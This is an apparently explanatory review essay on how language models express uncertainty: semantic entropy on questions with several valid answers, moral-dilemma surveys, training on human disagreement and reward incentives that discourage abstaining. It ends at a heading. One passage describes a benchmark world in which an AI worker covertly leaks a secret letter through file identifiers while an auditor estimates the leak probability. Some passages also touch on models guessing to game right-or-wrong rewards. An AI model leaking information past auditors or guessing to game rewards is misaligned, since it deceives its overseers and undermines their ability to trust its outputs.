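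The argument starts from a true distribution, p\*, which gives each valid answer a share of the probability. The model has its own distribution, p, over groups of answers with the same meaning, as in semantic entropy. The *cross-entropy* of the two measures how surprising answers drawn from p\* would be, on average, to someone who believed p. It is exactly the sum of two terms:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

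−Σ p\* log p = −Σ p\* log p\* + Σ p\* log(p\*/p)

The term H(p\*) is the entropy of the true answers. No model can reduce it, so it is the aleatoric part. The term KL(p\*‖p), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra surprise from predicting p when the truth is p\*. It is zero only when the two distributions match. A better model could remove it, so Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic part and the measure of the model's error.

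A good uncertainty signal would be high when the divergence is high. But a user can never see p\*, and sampling reveals only p.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

When only one answer is right, p\* gives it all the probability and H(p\*) is zero. The divergence is then −log of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. This section uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.61 if it was 1%.

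In this setting, high entropy implies high divergence, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot have put much of it on any answer, including the right one. With two candidate answers, for example, an entropy of 0.50 means that neither has more than 80% of the probability, so the divergence is at least −log 0.80, or 0.22.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but a well-trained model cannot be confidently wrong very often, and Tomov and colleagues derive a bound on how often. Suppose a model's divergence averages 0.3 over all questions, and on 60% of them it assigns one answer a probability of at least 99%. Each time that answer is wrong, the divergence is at least 4.61. For the average to stay at 0.3, such mistakes can make up at most 0.3/4.61, or 6.5%, of all questions. That is about 11% of the confident answers, so at least 89% of them are right.

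### Why the link breaks when several are right

Suppose that two answers, A and B, are equally valid. A perfect model would split its probability evenly between them, so a model can now have both high entropy and a divergence of zero. Good training also no longer pushes a model towards low entropy. The table shows four possible models.

| Model's split between A and B | Entropy | Divergence if only A is right | Divergence if both are equally right |
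|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The more confident models are better if only A is right, but the order reverses if both answers are right, and the 99/1 model goes from best to worst. Someone who sees only the split and its entropy cannot tell which column applies.

The same thing happens with any number of answers. Take any model distribution p over K answers:

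1. Suppose the true distribution happens to be p itself. The two match, so the divergence is zero.
2. Suppose instead that the only right answer is the one to which the model gave the least probability, p_min. The divergence is then −log p_min.
3. The smallest of K probabilities that add up to one cannot be more than 1/K. So the divergence in step 2 is at least log K.

The model's distribution is the same in both cases, and so is anything computed from it, such as its entropy, its top probability or the agreement among its samples. No such score can distinguish a perfect model from one with a divergence of at least log K. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only improves the estimate of p.

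This is a worst-case result and should not be given too much weight on its own. Even with one right answer, the 99/1 model's divergence is uncertain, because it is 0.01 if the answer is A and 4.61 if it is B. The bound on confident mistakes makes the smaller value likely in that case, and the main harm from ambiguity is that we can no longer count on this. The proof also covers only signals computed from p. A model's internal activations, or the confidence it states after rereading the question, might carry information about how many answers are valid.

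Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If two models each put all their probability on a different answer, they disagree as much as possible, which normally suggests that at least one of them hasn't learned the right answer. But if both answers are equally right, the average of the two models' predictions matches the correct distribution exactly.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues took questions for which they could estimate p\* from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. MAQA consists of clear questions with several answers. AmbigQA consists of real search queries, many of which have more than one reading. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini reword the questions to ask for a single answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

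They then estimated each answer's probability from how often the corresponding fact appears in English Wikipedia. For each answer, they searched 65 million short passages for any that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question. Because a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company, they had another model, Gemma 3 12B, check whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this left 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or shares of 35%, 36% and 29%. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", 188 passages remained for Elsa and 91 for Anna. They dropped any question that had an answer with no supporting passage. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

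For comparison, they used TriviaQA and treated each question as having one right answer. Their score is the chance that, of two questions picked at random, the one with the higher uncertainty signal also has the higher divergence. It is like AUROC, but with divergence in place of correctness. The table gives the scores for semantic entropy, which they computed from 30 samples per question. The "instruct" models have had further training in following instructions.

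| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy was a good signal on TriviaQA but close to useless on MAQA\*, and the other signals did little better there. Disagreement among three different models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA\*. Even a method designed for questions with several answers, which checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one, fell from 0.90 on TriviaQA to 0.60 on MAQA\* with Gemma 3 12B. Small networks trained to predict the divergence from a model's internal activations reached at most 0.65 on MAQA\*, so the information that the proof allows for was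 hard to find in those activations. Tomov and colleagues did not test stated confidence.

Scores on AmbigQA\* are probably higher because its questions are less ambiguous. The entropy of its true answers averages 0.64, compared with 1.11 for MAQA\*, and many of its questions have one dominant answer.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model often varies its answers because it doesn't know a valid one, so its entropy still indicates ignorance. A larger model is more likely to be varying among valid answers, as on the matched questions.

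The instruct models had a different problem. On most questions they gave the same answer in almost every sample, even when several answers were valid, so their entropy dropped to nearly zero. Some training methods are meant to prevent this by keeping several answers likely.

### When the signals point the wrong way

Tomov and colleagues also sorted the questions by the entropy of their true answers. The signals scored lower on more ambiguous questions, and many scored below 0.5 on the most ambiguous ones, meaning that higher uncertainty went with lower divergence. The last column of the A and B table shows why. When the valid answers are almost equally likely, a model needs high entropy to match them, so low entropy means high divergence.

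In principle, one could reverse the signal for such questions if one knew in advance how ambiguous each question was. Tomov and colleagues say that the obstacle is the lack of this knowledge rather than ambiguity itself.

This result isn't evidence that models become more confident as they become less reliable. In the example, the 99/1 and 50/50 models both always give a valid answer, so they would be equally reliable for a user who wanted one good answer. The 99/1 model is worse only in that it gives A far more often than p\* does.

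### Whether text frequency is the right standard

How much this kind of error matters depends on whether a model should match the distribution p\*. Tomov and colleagues reason that a language model learns to predict text, so an ideal one would reproduce the frequencies in its training data. They find that models come closer to p\* on facts that Wikipedia states more often, but concede that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as training data grows without limit.

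They repeated the counts in two much larger collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions. Gemma 3 12B's score on MAQA\* was 0.55 with RedPajama as the reference and 0.53 with the Pile. So the choice of text made little difference, although all three counts are valid references only if frequency in text is the right thing to measure.

In another check, they treated the counts as noisy evidence instead of exact shares. Scores fell as they gave the counts less weight, reaching 0.50 on MAQA\* and 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. They take this as support for their findings, but it could equally be a reason for caution. The check shows that a less precise reference makes a signal look worse, and the original reference may also be imprecise. Some of the drop from TriviaQA to MAQA\* may therefore come from errors in p\*.

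Human votes are the obvious alternative source for p\*. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses the two starred datasets, argues for text counts because disagreement between annotators may also reflect their mistakes and personal interpretations. That is a fair point about factual questions, but text counts are biased towards whatever people like to write about.

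A simulation in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows that the same correction can make a model better or worse calibrated, depending on the labels used to measure calibration. The simulation used a small classifier and a group of cases on which 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. The researchers applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and fitted it to the majority's labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full distribution of annotators' choices.

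For many questions with several valid answers, matching either reference seems irrelevant. A patient who asks for a diabetes drug, for example, does not want one picked at random, weighted by how often Wikipedia mentions each drug.

The fire triangle example shows that the divergence can assign more error to a model that is always right than to one that is sometimes wrong. A valid answer that never appears in the samples would make the divergence infinite, so Tomov and colleagues assign it a probability of 0.01. Under that rule, a model that always says "oxygen" has a divergence of about 2.2, though it is never wrong. A model that says "heat", "fuel" and "smoke" equally often is wrong a third of the time, but its divergence is only about 1.0.

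### What happens when reliability means being right

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, follow the usual standard and count any valid answer as correct. They built 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six valid answers. The questions come from templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years adds valid answers without changing the subject or wording. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

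| Number of valid answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of valid answers increased, the model was right more often but its samples agreed less, so sample agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. This is the reverse of the worrying pattern, in which confidence rises while reliability falls. The model's stated confidence hardly changed. It exceeded accuracy by 47 points on questions with one valid answer and by 31 points on questions with six, and the gap narrowed only because accuracy rose.

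When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, it is split among the valid answers. In one example, a model names a valid headache drug in 18 of 20 samples, with six naming acetaminophen and twelve naming ibuprofen. Acetaminophen therefore gets a confidence of only 0.3.

Model size mattered here too. As the number of valid answers rose from one to six, sample agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version. This test doesn't need an estimated p\*, and it still shows that signals from samples fail on questions with several answers. It is the better evidence that Tomov and colleagues have identified a practical problem, even though the failure it shows is underconfidence in good answers.

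### When the model lists every answer

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) reached a milder conclusion in *MAQA*. They wrote 2,042 questions with several answers each, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and asked models to list all the answers. They measured reliability by precision, the share of the listed answers that were correct. Between single-answer and multi-answer questions, the average AUROC fell from 0.664 to 0.612 for token-level entropy, but only from 0.787 to 0.781 for sample agreement.

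The result for sample agreement seems to contradict the later studies because the task was different. A model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle can give the same list every time, so its samples agree. If it has to name just one part, its samples may differ. Much of the disagreement between samples therefore comes from asking for only one of several valid answers, and a user who can ask for the whole list may avoid some of it.

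Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of ambiguity. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.810 for single-answer questions to 0.701 for clear general-knowledge questions with several answers. On AmbigQA, it fell less, from 0.786 for unambiguous questions to 0.762 for ambiguous ones. They attribute the smaller drop to the model usually settling on one reading, the same behaviour that produced misplaced confidence on questions with a missing detail.

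Settling on one reading looks harmless here because precision counts an answer as correct if it fits any of the listed readings, even one the user did not mean. The finding that ambiguous questions do less damage may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the signals.

In a more recent study, ambiguity weakened the signals by an amount somewhere between these results. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, also counted any listed answer as right, and scored signals by the prediction rejection ratio, as the study of matched questions did. For Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy scored 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on AmbigQA, which is clearly worse but still useful. They also note that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are themselves underspecified, so the comparison set used by Tomov and colleagues was more ambiguous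 than Tomov's team assumed. This probably makes little difference to that team's main result, because the signals still did well on that set.

If the obstacle is not knowing how ambiguous a question is, supplying that information should help. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a system to predict errors from semantic entropy, then added labels showing which questions were ambiguous. Its score on AmbigQA rose from 0.421 to 0.471. Replacing the true labels with a model's estimate of ambiguity raised the score further, to 0.513. An estimate of ambiguity should not help more than the true labels, so some of that gain must come from other information the estimate contains. Knowing about the ambiguity alone seems to give a modest benefit.

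The gain from adding the true labels was much larger on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Semantic entropy scored 0.086 alone and 0.968 with the labels. This is a special case because both "yes" and "no" counted as right on the disputed questions, so a label marking a question as disputed also showed that the model could not get it wrong.

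### Where the true probabilities are known

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) set the questions in *ProbabilityBench* in invented worlds, so they can calculate p\* instead of estimating it. In one world, an AI worker may leak a secret letter by writing it at a certain position in a file identifier. Half the workers do this, and the rest fill the identifier with random letters. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and finds one of those eight at that position. The probability of a leak is then (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26), or 0.76. The other two worlds are about whether scientific papers are accepted and whether companies default on debt. For each case, models read a short memo and some solved examples, then give a probability, which the benchmark scores by its divergence from the true one.

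Among the 16 models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the truth on paper acceptance, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. A smaller test varied the number of solved examples. On paper acceptance, increasing the number from zero to 50 reduced the divergence of Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203. The same examples raised the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model, from 0.199 to 0.411.

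In this world, 24.1% of papers succeed, and someone who ignored the memos and always said 24.1% would have a divergence of about 0.36. With no examples, Luna's stated probabilities were much more accurate than this constant guess, but giving it 50 examples made them less accurate than the guess. The results varied a lot between runs, and Luna did improve with examples in the debt world.

These figures show that the errors remain even with an exact reference, but they come from a different kind of test than the one by Tomov and colleagues. Each case has a single yes-or-no outcome, and the uncertainty comes from facts that the memo leaves out. The models also state the distribution directly, whereas semantic entropy estimates a model's uncertainty from the spread of its answers. The proof doesn't rule out a model accurately stating how likely each outcome is. A closer test would combine exact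 probabilities with questions that have several valid answers, and check whether the usual signals identify the cases where a model's distribution is wrong.

Dai and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about references based on a few votes or counts. If every case in a group has a true probability of one half, pairs of outcomes will still be two yeses a quarter of the time and two noes another quarter. Anyone who took those pairs at face value would conclude that the cases differ greatly. In the debt world, a method fitted to pairs of outcomes matched the pattern of pairs to within 0.017 on average but was 0.144 away from the true probabilities. Most references for ambiguous questions rest on more than two observations, but the fire triangle's shares come from only 88 passages, too few to establish that fuel is a more likely answer than oxygen.

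## Moral dilemmas without an agreed answer

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to do when someone's terminally ill mother asks for help to die. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for studying such questions that later researchers have reused.

### How the survey estimates a preference

The MoralChoice survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. Each has a short description and two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the choice is to refuse or to assist. Both sets draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and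 "do not deceive".

GPT-4 wrote the easy scenarios, and the researchers kept those in which at least two of three annotators thought one action was clearly better. For the hard set, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI model write more in the same style, and checked the results themselves. The researchers asked annotators which rules each action broke, but not which action they would choose. So the survey doesn't measure how much people disagree about its hard dilemmas, and some may not divide people much, such as whether to expose an employer who uses banned pesticides or stay silent.

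Because a model's answer can depend on how a question is asked, Scherrer and colleagues presented each dilemma in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in either order. One template told the model to answer "A" or "B", another told it to repeat the action it would choose, and the third told it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it preferred one action to the other. For each hard dilemma, they sampled ten answers per form, or 60 in all.

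The *action likelihood* is the total probability of all the replies that choose a given action. The researchers estimated it from the share of sampled answers that chose that action, and averaged it over the six forms to get the *marginal action likelihood*. They then measured uncertainty as the entropy of the two actions' likelihoods. This section uses base-2 logarithms for entropy, so an even split has an entropy of 1 and an 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72.

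The survey's prompts told models not to reply that they couldn't answer. If a model still gave no valid answer to one form of a dilemma, the researchers set the likelihood for that form to 0.5. A model that consistently declines to choose therefore gets the same likelihood as one that splits its answers evenly between the options.

### Certain under each wording, divided between them

A marginal likelihood of 50% can have very different causes. To separate them, Scherrer and colleagues calculated the average entropy within each wording, and a consistency score that starts at 1 and falls as the answers to different wordings diverge. If p_z is a model's split between the actions under wording z, and p̄ is the average split, then:

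consistency = 1 − average of KL(p_z‖p̄)

KL divergence, used earlier to measure a model's error on questions with several valid answers, here compares a model with itself. The entropy of the average split equals the average entropy within wordings plus the inconsistency (1 minus the consistency). The table shows four imaginary models, each given the mother's request in two wordings.

| Model | Refuses under wording 1 | Refuses under wording 2 | Average | Entropy within wordings | Consistency | Entropy of the average |
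|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| S | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |

Model Q chooses an action with complete confidence each time, but its choice changes with the wording. Testing only one wording would suggest that it had a firm moral view. A model that always answered "A" would produce the same pattern, because reordering the actions changes which one "A" stands for. Model P is undecided under every wording, and only Model S has a clear preference.

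### Clear preferences in the larger models of 2023

Of the 28 models in the survey, most chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios. Six models, most of them small, were uncertain even in these scenarios, for different reasons. The three from OpenAI resembled Q in giving confident answers that changed with the wording or the order of the options. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, answered consistently but with low confidence.

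Most models were uncertain on the hard dilemmas, as one would hope. Seven, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, were more confident, with an average entropy of 0.7, roughly that of an 80/20 split. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also tended to choose the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four mostly refused to assist in a mother's suicide, but GPT-4 strongly disagreed with the other three on whether to force medicine on a sister who refuses it.

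The difference between the easy and hard scenarios is weaker evidence about ambiguity than the matched questions, because the hard descriptions average 36 words against 15 for the easy ones, and a different model wrote most of them.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the larger commercial models views that carried over to ambiguous cases. This explanation fits most of the seven models, but not Google's open model Flan-T5 XL, which had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks. It was the largest of the Flan models in the survey, so size may also matter.

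### Can confidence in a value be an error?

When a dilemma has no agreed answer, reliability could mean giving the same answer however the question is worded, since accuracy can't be measured. A user who asks for advice should not get the opposite answer because the options came in a different order, and researchers can test for this without knowing what people think about the dilemma. But a model can also be consistent by always following a crude rule.

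The other candidate is a match with the spread of human judgements, which requires people's votes and can conflict with stability. Suppose 60% of people would refuse the mother's request and 40% would assist. A model whose choices matched this spread would be perfectly calibrated to opinion. It would also be useless as an adviser, because it would advise six users in ten to refuse and four to assist, for no reason related to their situations.

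The conflict arises because the survey uses action likelihood to measure both how consistently a model makes a choice and how confident it is that the choice is right. A model can choose consistently without being confident, just as a judge can find a case very close and still rule the same way every time it comes up. The model could, for example, always advise refusal while adding that many thoughtful people disagree.

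A model that refuses in 95% of samples may have a stable value that its developer intended. In that case, the 95% rate is a success, and a later fall to 60% could mean that the model's dispositions have drifted. Alternatively, the model may be treating a question that divides people as settled, and giving its users false certainty about the answer.

Confidence on a moral dilemma becomes an error when the model is confident about a claim that can be checked, for example that nearly everyone would refuse, or that there is no serious case on the other side. It can also be an error by the developer's standards, if the developer wanted the model to present both sides. A forced choice between A and B tests for neither error, so it can show that a model is decisive but not that it is overconfident.

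Some evaluations score answers to moral dilemmas against an answer key. Scherrer and colleagues designed the hard dilemmas in their survey so that neither action would be clearly preferable, and scoring them against a supposedly correct action rewards confidence in one side. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, ran the survey on nine models and reported that the best one matched "commonsense" on only 74.3% of the hard dilemmas, which they interpreted as a weakness in moral discernment. They also found that answers to the hard dilemmas were less consistent across question types, a more useful result because it doesn't depend on an answer key.

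### More decisive models, and a comparison with people

Sauter and Schirmer (*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026) repeated the survey on 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 302 of the hard dilemmas and again took 60 samples for each. Most models were now decisive, with likelihoods bunched near 0 or 1. For 19 of the 22, the median likelihood of the rule-breaking action was below 50%, and newer models from most companies followed the rules more strictly than older ones. On a subset of 108 dilemmas, the closed models came within ten points of an even split 6% of the time, compared with 14% for the open ones.

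These models can't be giving contradictory answers like model Q, since an average near 0 or 1 is possible only if nearly every wording gets the same choice. But the contrast with 2023 may be smaller than it looks. Several of the larger models were already decisive then, and Sauter and Schirmer kept only dilemmas in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule, which makes it easier to decide by following the rule.

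Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, which supplies some of the human data missing from the original survey. On 12 of the 20, between 30% and 70% of people chose the rule-breaking action. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models' likelihoods of choosing that action fell in the same range on at most four dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer call these models overconfident because they were decisive even where their preferences differed from people's.

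That is right by the standard of human spread, but to meet this standard a model must also hesitate on the same dilemmas as people. Two small older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, were in the middle range about as often as people were. But when the researchers sorted each dilemma into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous", these models matched the human category only 30% to 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, so their uncertainty looks like noise. GPT-4o mini had the best match, at 65%.

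The human figures are rough. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so if the researchers divided them evenly, only about 33 people judged each version. With so few people, a true 50% split could easily come out as 40% or 60%. The participants were also mostly young and European, and the researchers told them to answer intuitively.

The other versions added details that might reasonably matter. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The variants mention the further deaths this could prevent, describe the hostages' screams, or make the hostages the reader's own family. Most of these details made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule, and they shifted people's answers by 8 to 12 points. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely close to an even split on the original dilemmas, yet they often reversed their choice when the consequences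 or emotions became more vivid. So a likelihood near 0 or 1 does not mean that a preference will hold when details are added. People respond to the same details, so this sensitivity is not necessarily a fault.

Slightly newer models also mostly keep the same verdict when a scenario is reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model reached the same verdict on at least nine of those pairs, whether or not it reasoned before answering. With only ten pairs, the true rates of agreement could be noticeably lower.

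All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios when they answered without reasoning. On the other 21, agreement between them was close to chance, partly because Madur selected these scenarios for having at least one dissenting model. But a single model's verdict rarely changed between repeated samples, so in most of these splits each model is fairly sure of its answer. Some of the models are therefore consistently wrong if these scenarios have right answers, and if they don't, a model's certainty may depend more on who trained it than on the dilemma.

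With reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

These studies show that models up to spring 2026 usually make firm choices and repeat them under simple rewordings. They give much less information about stated confidence. Madur collected a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each verdict, but left the calibration analysis to the released data files. The studies also don't show what models would do if they were free to say that people disagree on the question, as they more often are with users.

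### Cases that written guidelines leave open

If confident answers reflect intended values, models should be more confident where their developer's guidelines settle a case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that such guidelines leave open or answer inconsistently. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other, and collected replies from twelve models. They scored every reply on each value from 0 (strongly against it) to 6 (strongly in favour), and used the spread of scores to measure disagreement. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

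The most informative comparison is of five OpenAI models trained to follow the same published document. All five replies failed a check against that document in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the guidelines. For example, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and they may be unable to do both when a request could be legitimate research. Other guidelines were vague. Models are supposed to be objective, but on whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, one reply stressed fairness and another stressed the market.

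It is hard to argue that a firm answer to such a case reflects a value the developer wrote down. The answer may be a by-product of training, and two models trained on the same document can learn different answers. The five models also differ in size and ability, so some of the disagreement may come from weaker models following the guidelines less well. The check relied on three AI judges, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of replies.

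Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about what the guidelines require, and each model may still be sure of its own answer, as Madur's results suggest. Testing this would require giving one model the same open case in several wordings, as MoralChoice does.

### Training a model on human disagreement

Developers can train models on people's votes to make them reflect how opinion is divided. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, did this with three small models and two datasets of human judgements, Dilemmas and Anecdotes. In Dilemmas, crowd workers chose the less ethical of two actions. Anecdotes consists of stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Before and after training, the researchers compared the probabilities each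 model gave to the possible answers with the human judgements. The table gives the cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved, but a model that gave each answer 50% every time would score 0.693, assuming natural logarithms. On Dilemmas, all three models started out worse than that, and only Llama ended up better. A second score, which models the whole distribution of votes, improved by 24% to 32% in five of the six cases and by 5% in the other. According to the abstract, the trained Mistral model was on a par with GPT-4o, which scored 0.669 on Dilemmas without extra training. The text gives Mistral's score as 0.6699, but the table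 gives 0.6999, and only the table's figure fits the reported improvement of 1.26%.

GPT-4o had the best cross-entropy on Dilemmas before any training, but the worst result on the second score, and it gave about 90% to one answer or the other whatever the scenario. A model can pick the majority's answer and still be wrong about how divided people are. When asked to compare posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for his lack of trust, 80% of people thought the anger was less ethical. GPT-4 gave that answer a probability of 99.8%. Senthilkumar and colleagues say that it "excelled" here, which is true if the aim is to pick the majority's answer, but not if the aim is to represent the disagreement, because its probability barely reflects the 20% of people who thought otherwise.

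The Anecdotes results have the same problem, because the researchers reduced the votes to "right" or "wrong" according to the majority. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting the majority's verdict more often, without estimating the split in votes any better. The researchers also did not test whether the trained models gave the same answer when the wording changed.

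## Training that rewards only correct answers

Few developers train models on divided votes, and much of the training behind current reasoning models uses problems with one accepted answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts many such problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a model gets no credit for pointing out that a question is unclear.

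### Why abstaining never pays

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If its chance of being correct is p, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct raises its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that answering is the better choice whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. They also find that most of the popular evaluations they examined grade answers as either right or wrong. A developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty can therefore expect lower scores on those evaluations.

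A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice when a model is likely enough to be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

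Such penalties are hard to use in practice. *KARL* (2026) reports that the plain 1-or-0 reward made models more accurate but eliminated abstention. A fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1, which corresponds to t = 0.5, often made models abstain on every question. One likely reason is that early in training a model is wrong more often than right, so abstaining is the better choice on most questions. Once it abstains on everything, it no longer gives answers that could earn a reward.

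*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. A model could earn the maximum reward by never answering, but the training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which probably prevented this.

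The incentive may not be the only reason models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate the two empirically.

### How training can drop one of two readings

The same reward affects how a model treats a question with two readings. Suppose that 51% of the people who ask a question mean the first reading and 49% mean the second, and that the answer key contains only what each person meant. If the model answers the first reading with probability r, its average reward is

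0.51r + 0.49(1 − r) = 0.49 + 0.02r

The expected reward is highest when r is 1, meaning the model always answers the first reading. Its expected reward is then 0.51, compared with 0.5002 if it splits its answers 51 to 49 to match what users mean. Training therefore pushes the model to drop the second reading, although almost half of its users mean it. After that, its samples all agree, its semantic entropy is zero and its token-level confidence is close to 1, but it is right only 51% of the time.

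*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Average reward is a linear function of the probabilities a model gives its possible responses, so the model can always put all its probability on some single response without lowering that average. The paper also concludes that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. For example, a model asked to name an actor who has played Spider-Man earns the same reward if it varies its answer among the actors who have. The incentive to drop alternatives therefore applies to input ambiguity but not to answer ambiguity.

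Even for input ambiguity, the incentive to favour the more common reading can be weak. If users split 51 to 49 between two readings, moving ten percentage points of probability from the second to the first raises the average reward by only 0.002. If they split 90 to 10, the gain is 0.08. RLVR also relies heavily on maths and programming problems, most of which have one reading, so training may rarely include ambiguous questions. The calculation gives the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but only experiments can show how much the model's behaviour changes.

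The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so any change in stated confidence must be a side effect.

### What happens to confidence

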